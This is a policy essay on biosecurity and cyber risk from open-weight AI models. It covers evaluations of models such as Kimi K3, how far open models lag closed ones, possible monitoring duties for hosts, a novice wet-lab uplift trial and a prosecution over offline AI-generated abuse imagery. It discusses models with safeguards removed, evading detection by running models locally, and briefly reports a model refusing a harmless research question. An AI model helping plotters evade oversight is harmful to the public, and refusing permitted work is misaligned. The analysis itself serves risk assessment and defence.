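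K3 did worse on a test of exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The test uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious result is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The American models were tested with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. So an ordinary user might get more help with an attack from K3 than from a stronger closed model that blocks the request. The simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

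All of this evidence is about hacking, and K3 could easily be better or worse at biology than its place on the hacking test suggests. A model attacking a computer gets feedback within seconds on whether each step worked and can try again, but a person doing laboratory work may wait days for a result and then describe it badly to the model.

No official biology evaluation of K3 appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest equivalent is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison models. That finding concerns refusals and does not establish how good the answers were.

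SaferAI, a non-profit, put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given. K3 came out a month later and beat GLM-5.2 on hacking, so it is probably not much worse at biology, though that is a guess.

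The governments may know more than they have published. A former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. The good reasons for withholding a biology test's questions and the model's answers don't apply to a one-line finding on whether K3 gives a novice serious help once someone has removed its refusals. The speed of the hacking assessment suggests that the institutes could produce a preliminary finding quickly if ministers wanted one.

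### How far behind are open models?

Most of the recent estimates put the best open-weight models between three and seven months behind the best closed ones. The estimates vary depending on what the researchers measured and when.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model four months older on short tasks, and as one nearly seven months older in long simulated attacks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

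In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months, using GLM-5.3, the next version. The two organisations use different tests, so the gap had not necessarily widened since July. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a public closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag behind the frontier could be longer.

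His dates also show how much the lag depends on when it is measured. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Closed models kept improving, and by the eve of K3.1 Pro's release, about 100 days later, K3 was more than six months behind. K3.1 Pro cut the gap to 64 days, but a month later it was back to 93. This assumes that no better open-weight model appeared in between. Quoting only the release-day lag makes open models look closer to closed models than they usually are.

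The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident. If so, the shorter estimates understate how far open-weight models are behind.

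| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General ability, K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |

None of these figures measures the lag in biology. One of the few direct comparisons there is still SecureBio's finding that no leading open-weight model had matched GPT-5.5's virology score by April. Developers can also make one ability lag on purpose. Moonshot measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and reduced that ability before publishing the weights, as Maier describes. K3.1 Pro's general score may therefore overstate its hacking ability, and a developer could try the same with biology. The reduction might not survive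 retraining by someone who wanted the ability back.

### The longer wait for a home computer

A person working alone at home has to wait until a much smaller model reaches the same level. In the best-known estimate of that wait, Epoch AI calculated in August 2025 that models able to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best closed models from six to twelve months earlier. The largest models in its comparison had about 33 billion parameters, and K3 is roughly 85 times bigger.

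OpenAI's o1, for example, was among the best models in the world when it came out in December 2024, and it scores 52 on the general index that Epoch AI used. Less than eight months later, in July 2025, Alibaba released a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that scores 53, but it was slightly behind o1 on the three other measures in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

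Epoch AI had not listed an update to this estimate by late November 2026, and it is now more than a year old. Scores on Epoch's general index allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scores 147.3. A ten-month gap is near the top of the 2025 range, but the margin of error on the Qwen score is wide enough to change the gap by months.

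One practitioner expects much slower progress. In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that a model running on one gaming card will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. If both are right, a home computer will be able to run a model as capable as GPT-5.2 about two years after GPT-5.2 came out. By Epoch AI's rule, this should happen by the end of 2026.

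Epoch AI and Osman may be answering different questions. Epoch AI compared benchmark scores, while Osman may be thinking of long tasks, in which small models tend to lose track of what they are doing. Someone preparing an attack over several months would need help with long tasks. Small models also tend to know fewer obscure facts than large ones, which should limit them more in specialised biology than in school mathematics. For both reasons, I expect small models to take longer than six months to provide useful biological help. A government should still plan on the shorter estimate, because being ready a year late would do much more harm than being ready a year early.

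Until a small model catches up, anyone who wants that level of ability has to go through a company. For GPT-5.2's level, that company was at first OpenAI. From June 2026, it could also be one that hosts GLM-5.2 or rents out servers large enough to run it. The period from June 2026 until a small model catches up lasts about 18 months by Osman's forecast, but six months at most by Epoch AI's estimate, and it might not exist at all by that estimate. After that, companies see only the users who choose to go through them.

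Publishing a large model also tends to shorten the wait for a comparable small one, because other developers can train small models on its answers. Epoch AI's data include versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters, both from the same week in January 2025 as R1. The larger version scores 41 on the index where o1 scores 52, so it lost a good deal of R1's capability, but a model of that size caught up with o1 only six months later.

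### Who could hold records of someone using K3

Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run short of computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to serve the model on their own machines. For most people who want K3, one of these hosts is the obvious choice. The host can keep or scan their messages, and a bank will have a record of the payment.

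Someone who rents a server and loads K3 onto it himself leaves fewer traces, mainly billing and usage records. If the police suspect him, they can ask for these records and perhaps for whatever is still on the rented disk. The records alone are unlikely to arouse suspicion, since start-ups and university groups routinely rent the same machines.

The repository may have a record of which account or internet address downloaded the weights. This is the weakest of the three records because it doesn't show whether the downloader ever used the model, and it misses anyone who got a copy from a friend.

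### Should these companies have a duty to look?

The suggestions from Kapoor and colleagues and from Tech Against Terrorism are much less detailed than a law would need to be. The strongest candidate for a law is a duty on hosts, because only they, of the three, see the conversation. A government could require hosts of the most capable models to scan for dangerous chemical and biological requests, keep the flagged exchanges for a limited time and have a rule for when to call the police.

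Cost is a serious objection, since hosts compete on price. AISI estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a human reviewer cost $30 an hour (an invented wage), ten minutes on one flagged conversation would cost $5, about four times the price of all 100 million DeepSeek tokens. Automatic scanning is much cheaper, and developers could publish a suitable classifier alongside their weights so that each host didn't have to build one. A small host would still struggle to pay for specialists who can tell a worrying virology question from a normal one, and might do better sharing them with other hosts.

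The privacy objection is strongest for hospitals, law firms and others who chose a host because it promised to store nothing. For organisations whose identity they have checked, hosts could scan text without storing it by copying the alerts-only system that OpenAI is testing. But investigators would then have much less evidence to work with, and Anthropic's chikungunya case depended on stored text.

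A national law can't reach every host in countries that impose no such duty. A determined plotter could look for one of these hosts, though the host might co-operate with the police later. Incomplete coverage would still catch people who use whatever is convenient, as most of the blocked users in the known cases did. An agreement among the few countries where most of the large hosts operate would achieve much more than one country acting alone, though it is hard to imagine the United States and China agreeing on what a host should report.

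In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. The proposal was aimed at foreign hackers and would not have covered an American amateur who rented a server to run a model somebody else had trained. Extending identity checks to everyone who rents very large machines would be fairly cheap, because these customers spend a lot and usually have accounts already. Requiring the firms to monitor what their customers do on the machines would be a far bigger step, because it would expose the trade secrets and personal data of every business that rents a server, even though there may be no malicious user to find.

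A repository can do most before a model spreads. It could refuse to carry stripped versions of the most dangerous models, or release new models in stages. Developers sometimes stage releases themselves. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By mid-October Epoch AI ranked it as the top open-weight model for hacking, so the head start was apparently short. A few weeks can help people who fix software, but they help much less against biological attacks, since nobody can develop and stockpile a vaccine in that time.

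Requiring everyone who downloads a model to prove their identity is harder to justify. The repository would collect a long list of students, researchers and companies, and anyone on it could pass on a copy of the model. For a model like K3, the check would also mostly affect people who are no threat, because an amateur can't run it at home.

Duties on hosts and server firms work only while a model is too big for a home computer, so a fixed list of models would soon be out of date. The law would have to cover any model that is currently too big to run on a gaming graphics card and dangerous enough to justify the duties, and a regulator would need to test models regularly against both conditions. Applying the same duties to a 30-billion-parameter model would burden every small company that hosts one, while an attacker could avoid them by running the model at home.

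## A laboratory trial with 153 novices: from advice to practical work

Any model a plotter runs at home can only give him advice. He still has to do the practical work, and a biological attack requires a lot of it. Models now score higher than experts on written biology tests, but an untrained person may be unable to put their advice into practice.

The best evidence on this comes from a trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. A group of novices worked in a laboratory, half with help from the leading AI models of the time and half with only the internet. The half with AI help were no more successful at the main set of tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Earlier hands-on studies had mostly been short or involved ten people or fewer.

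### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 adults in the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects, so they probably found a textbook easier to follow than most people would. They all took a four-hour course in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

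The internet group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The AI group could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group could ask another person for help. In these respects, the AI group was in much the same position as an attacker with a web browser and a model whose safeguards have been removed.

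The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers gave them safety training and a list of goals but no instructions. Participants chose their own materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless type of virus, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

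### Few people in either group finished

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

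Most of the other results favoured the AI group. About 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 per cent and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference, although excluding people who drop out can bias a randomised comparison. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

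Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished. AI probably helped a little, but the trial can't establish how much.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, the AI users came to think less of the models' help, while the people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them.

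### What the trial could have missed

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people finished that the trial had a much lower chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a trial of this size would have detected the change only 36 per cent of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time. The null result is fairly good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

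The result still surprised people, because specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result.

The same writer points out that a trial like this measures both the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. Many participants may not have learned to use the models well. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But the people who used the models most were not significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone may not improve results.

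The trial was easier than a real attack would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. Nobody had to handle a dangerous pathogen or hide their work, and even a finished virus would not be a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could set up a laboratory or complete such a project on their own.

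Practical inexperience stopped most novices, even in these favourable conditions, but five people completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without an instructor or AI.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

A later reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, suggests that a lack of manual skill only partly explains the low success rates. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, because its first step, choosing which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, can be done at a desk.

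The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, the problem had seemed to be the manual laboratory work. If all 12 were among those 29, the success rate for the manual part was about 41 per cent.

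Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. Of these, 29 made the right choice, and 12 of the 29 succeeded. If good advice had led all 60 to the right choice, the same success rate would have produced about 25 successes. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Manual skill was also a real obstacle, since 17 people failed even after choosing correctly.

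Model developers can fix bad advice much more easily than they can give someone practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials of more advanced models to find more uplift.

### Have newer models changed the result?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Most of the other evidence comes from work at a computer, where AI has helped novices far more than in the laboratory.

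*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, some of them for up to 13 hours. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. In Active Site's trial, however, models of the same generation made no clear difference to whether novices could finish the laboratory work.

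The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so an amateur may fail to get the best from a model even when the task involves no manual work.

Research by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) falls between the two studies. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. AISI checked the plans in a real laboratory, but writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models are up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Expert help is usually most useful when the recipient can describe the problem accurately, which novices often can't do.

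Models from autumn 2026 still have trouble planning laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced supervisor could give such a hint, but a novice would not know the model needed one. The test may exaggerate the weakness, because answers were marked against what the laboratory actually did, and another choice might have been reasonable. Original research is also more open-ended than repeating an established procedure.

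Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026).

A new trial would settle more than any of this. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with what a government might spend responding to the result. According to METR, skilled staff are harder to find than money, and a team of four spent over a year on the first trial. The METR writer proposes running such trials about twice a year, but only where a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards if the result is bad, which excludes open-weight models.

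Governments could get round this by testing the best closed models and using the results to forecast what later open-weight models could do. The forecast would have to arrive quickly to be useful. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the results came out in February 2026, when most of the time before the largest open-weight models caught up would already have passed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the improvement. A doubling would still be a very serious concern for governments, given how many people an outbreak could kill.

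### Does practical skill remain the main barrier?

Specialists disagree about how long attackers' inexperience will keep protecting the public. Much of the dispute is about tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and find hard to put into words.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, thinks threat assessments give too much weight to written information. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received extensive instructions and samples from the institute that had designed the weapon, yet took five years to produce it. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. She argues that if professionals with those instructions needed that much help, a chatbot's instructions won't be enough for an amateur, who also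 can't tell when the chatbot is wrong.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that this lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to follow a whole procedure reliably or recognise common failures, and years to diagnose an undocumented failure. However, they believe that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They note that thousands of students, some still at school, compete each year to engineer biological systems.

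Those students are weak evidence about someone working alone, since most of them presumably have teachers and a working laboratory. Stepnogorsk is not a close comparison either, because its staff were trying to produce a weapon for a superpower's arsenal, and a lone attacker might settle for something far cruder.

More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be much harder because it depends on tacit knowledge, so the result supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that the harder problem is making every stage work, including the later stages that turn an organism into a weapon. The trial did not test those later stages.

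Practical skill still looks like the main barrier to a biological attack by an amateur, and AI tutoring probably lowers it unevenly. An AI tutor can already help a user choose a method, recognise a common mistake and decide to try again. It helps much less when an experiment fails for a reason the user has not noticed and so never mentions. Even so, it would be a mistake to plan as if the barrier were permanent.

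### One person with a local model and no instructor

The trial's results may apply better to someone running a model on a home computer than to someone using the best closed models of late 2026. On Epoch AI's general index, a model small enough for a home computer now scores slightly below o3, one of the models that the AI group used. Nobody seems to have checked whether small models have also stopped making the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. If they have not, their users would get roughly the kind of help that made little difference in 2025.

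Someone with much larger hardware could run a stronger model than the participants had. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) informally compared models by having an expert molecular biologist grade their answers to a harmless research question. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each scored 85 per cent at best and Claude Opus 5 scored 75, while the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question and one judge are too few to establish a ranking. The models also had tools for searching scientific papers and ran through a hosted service, so the comparison did not test private use.

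A lone plotter has more time than the participants, who had 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. At 20 hours a week, he would pass that total in eight weeks and work more than six times as long in a year. The extra time could matter a great deal, because the AI group tended to get further through the tasks without finishing them more often, and another year might have turned some of that partial progress into success. It is less certain that he would persevere, since 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions even though Active Site was paying them.

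He would also have no instructor. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology with plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching a practitioner and then failing repeatedly under supervision. The participants had no instructor either, but the organisers tested their samples against clear standards and an outside laboratory checked their DNA within a day, which was almost as useful. Without these checks, someone working at home might spend weeks building on a step that had already failed. His model could not identify the failure unless he gave it the right evidence. He would also have to find the equipment and materials that the trial provided free.

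### Chemical and explosive plots

These findings don't carry over to every kind of weapon. There seems to be no comparable public trial for chemical weapons or explosives, and it is hard to imagine an ethics board approving a realistic one.

Biological work is unusually hard for novices because it involves living material, many stages that depend on one another, and failures that are often invisible. Explosives present fewer of these difficulties, and people without scientific training have built bombs for well over a century. Inexperience can easily kill the maker, but it has never reliably protected the public. With explosives, the main danger from a model is that it saves time or corrects a mistake for someone who might have succeeded anyway.

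Chemical weapons fall in between. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and ample money, killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin in Tokyo in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Few lone plotters have comparable resources, but a crude attack with a toxic chemical would require much less than what the cult attempted.

The trial's reassuring result therefore applies least to the attacks that amateurs are most likely to attempt. A bomb plot may also leave little time between the first question to a model and the attack, so losing a provider's warning could matter more than it would in a biological plot that takes a novice many months of practical work.

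## The Anderegg prosecution: how an offence involving an offline AI model came to light

Nobody can yet study how the police find an attack plotter who runs a model on his own machine, because no such case is publicly known. But prosecutors have charged people with using downloadable models to generate images of child sexual abuse. One of the best-documented American cases is that of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Holmen, Wisconsin, who was arrested in May 2024. The Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* lists four charges: producing, distributing and possessing obscene depictions of minors, and transferring obscene material to a minor under 16. He had not stood trial on any of them when an appeals court ruled on part of the case in August 2026, so the account of what he did is still an allegation.

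Prosecutors say Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, a Stability AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions. They allege he downloaded it, installed it on his personal laptop and added components that other users had made. If so, no AI company handled his requests. Kimi K3 is far too big for a home computer, but capable image generators could already run on one in 2023. The case therefore gives some idea of how detection works when offenders can run the model they want at home.

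### One day of messages

In October 2023 an Instagram user sent AI-generated images to a 15-year-old in direct messages and explained which model he had used to make them. Instagram's owner, Meta, reported the account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passed two tips to investigators in Wisconsin in November. The investigators obtained the contents of the account with a warrant and used information from Instagram to trace the user to the internet connection at Anderegg's home. They searched the house in February 2024 and seized his laptop, two phones and other devices.

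According to the Justice Department's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024), Anderegg was "only caught because Instagram detected and reported" messages he had sent on a single day. The prosecutors were trying to persuade a judge to keep him in custody before trial, so they had a reason to stress how easily he could offend unnoticed. But their chronology supports the claim, since nothing in it suggests that anyone noticed his use of the model until he wrote to somebody about it.

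Four years earlier, investigators had noticed someone at his home trying to download known abuse material over a file-sharing network. They searched the house in 2020, but the Justice Department had not brought charges over that investigation by the time it filed its brief. Both leads came from activity that reached beyond the house, and neither came from an AI company.

Meta also had an established channel for its report. US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they become aware of it, although it does not require them to search for it. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), NCMEC received about 36.2 million reports in 2023. Only about 4,700 of them, or one in 7,700, were flagged as involving generative AI. OpenAI had no comparable duty or channel when it reviewed the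 Tumbler Ridge account.

Even with a duty to report and a channel for doing so, about four months passed between the messages and the search. The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) places the alleged production of images between 20 October and 28 December 2023, so some of it may have happened after investigators received the tips.

### What the laptop added

The tips concerned images sent to one teenager. Investigators say they found the model on the laptop, along with evidence connecting Anderegg to the Instagram account and more than 13,000 AI-generated images, hundreds or possibly thousands of them of the kind that led to the charges. The wider investigation also led Wisconsin to charge him separately with sexually assaulting a child under 13. If the allegations are true, a report about one day's messages led investigators to far more serious conduct than Meta could have known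 about.

Meta could examine its records without already suspecting anyone, and its report gave the police their suspect. The laptop held much more information, but the police could get it only once they had a reason to search the house. A provider's records can therefore serve as a warning, but data on a suspect's own computer is evidence that doesn't start an investigation by itself.

When someone runs a model locally, no AI provider has the record that could have warned of misuse. The user's machine may still hold evidence, as it apparently did here. So it can be misleading to say that a private model leaves no trace, or to take comfort from the traces it often leaves.

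If the user had asked a company's image generator for the same pictures, the company would probably also have had a record of the offence earlier than Meta did. It could have refused his requests and reported him before he had any images to send. Meta could act only after he had sent the images to a child, though its report may have protected other children.

Meta's record depends on its ability to read the messages. The Justice Department warned in its brief that if Instagram encrypted direct messages by default, probably only the recipient would be able to detect what a user sent. The recipient, who in a case like this one might be a 15-year-old, could still report it. Investigators who rely on messaging platforms to make up for the loss of AI providers' records may lose that source too, for reasons unrelated to AI.

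### Where the case stands

The possession charge has failed so far. District judge James Peterson held that the First Amendment protects possession of such material in one's own home, and prosecutors appealed, The Independent reported in March 2025. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision on 25 August 2026. The charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor still stand.

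Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion, which relies on three Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for images of real children, because a ban on possessing them helps protect the victims. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to images made without a real child. The government concedes that the images in the charges against Anderegg don't depict an actual child, so *Stanley* applies to him.

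The government's main new argument was that AI images have become almost impossible to tell from photographs, which makes it harder to prosecute people who possess images of real children. It also feared that investigators would waste time searching for children who don't exist. The judges had "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to such different technology, but they found that the Supreme Court had already rejected the same arguments and that they had to follow its decision. Two of the three said they would welcome new guidance. There seems to be no report of a petition to the Supreme Court. The usual 90-day deadline passed on 23 November, though the government could have asked for more time or for a rehearing.

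The decision shows how little of a person's private use of his own computer may be criminal in the United States, though it doesn't give anyone a right to build a weapon at home. *Stanley* protects what someone reads in private as well as what he watches, so a man who only reads a model's answers about explosives has probably committed no offence. He can commit one when he begins to act on them. Even if the police learned that he was running a model stripped of its safeguards, that alone might not justify a search.

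Other countries are trying to outlaw the model itself. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), a British bill that was close to becoming law in March 2026 would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse imagery. The European Union is negotiating a similar ban, and no US federal law explicitly bans such models. Such an offence lets the police bring a charge once they have found the model, and it may deter people from sharing copies, but it doesn't help the police discover that a particular person has one.

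A government could consider the same approach for models altered to help with weapons, but the offence would be hard to define. A language model that never refuses has legitimate uses, such as research, while a model built to produce abuse imagery has no obvious one. The law would have to either cover only models trained specifically on weapons material or require proof that the owner intended harm. The narrower law would miss most plotters who download a general-purpose model with its refusals removed, and requiring proof of intent would add little to existing laws against preparing an attack.

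### How many offenders work offline?

There seems to be no sound estimate of how much of this imagery people make with offline models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed from the internet, publishes the most useful related figures. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 customised models on a single dark web forum. The foundation says that small add-on files of this kind can run entirely offline and that this makes detection exceptionally difficult.

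The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* lists 491 reports containing AI-generated abuse imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. The number of AI-generated videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The foundation thinks open-source video models, several of which came out in 2025, may have contributed to the rise. Its analysts saw offenders start using these models immediately.

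Part of that rise reflects a shift from still images to videos. Jacques (2026) reports in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* that the total number of AI-generated images and videos rose by only 14 per cent, and the foundation's totals imply that still images fell by about a third. The figures also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports. Above all, they cover only shared material. Images that someone makes on a laptop and shows to nobody are not counted, just as they would not have appeared in Meta's records.

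These figures can't show how common private use is, but they suggest that offenders will move quickly to downloadable models when those models meet their needs. People planning attacks may not always prefer the most convenient chatbot.

People planning attacks alone may still be slower to switch to local models. Makers of abuse imagery exchange models and technical advice in forums, but a lone attacker has no such help unless he risks asking for it. He also has less reason to switch while commercial chatbots often answer him, though that would change if providers became much better at refusing and reporting such requests.

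### Would a weapons plotter come to notice in the same way?

The Justice Department says Anderegg sent the images to a child and also used them to attract other offenders. This contact with other people made him visible, and a lone attacker has much less need for it. Some attackers boast to a friend or post a threat, and the friend or platform may report them, but a company like Meta has nothing to find if an attacker tells nobody.

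A platform would also find his messages harder to judge. An employee who sees an image of child abuse usually knows to report it to the authorities, even if they can't tell whether the child is real, but a question about a toxic chemical usually has an innocent explanation. Detection through other platforms should therefore work better for abuse imagery than for attack plots. In Anderegg's case, it depended on messages from one day.

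In another respect the plotter is more exposed, because he still has practical work to do that suppliers, neighbours or relatives may notice. Someone who makes abuse imagery can complete the offence of production at his desk, since the model's output is itself illegal. A plotter's physical purchases may provide a warning before anyone is hurt, though that depends on whether sellers know what to look for and whom to tell.

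If one of them does report him, the evidence on his computer may help the police before the attack. Suppose a shopkeeper reports an odd purchase and the buyer says it was for his garden. The purchase can't show whether he is telling the truth, but months of conversations with a model about causing casualties could. The police would need enough evidence to search his home, and they might find nothing useful there. Still, evidence on a private machine can help prevent an attack if something else leads the police to it in time.

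The time police have to act varies greatly with the weapon. After a four-month delay, like the one before the search of Anderegg's house, they might still be able to stop a novice's biological plot but be far too late to stop a simple bomb. They would presumably treat a tip about a bomb as more urgent than one about images, but whoever noticed the first sign would have to recognise it and call them.

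## DNA synthesis screening: does detection shift to physical procurement?

If nobody can read an attacker's conversations with a locally run model, the obvious alternative is to monitor what the attacker buys. In biology, most of the attention has gone to synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a sequence that the customer sends as a file. A model can write the sequence but can't make the DNA itself. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the point at which a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material, and report that researchers still see it as the key place to intercept misuse.

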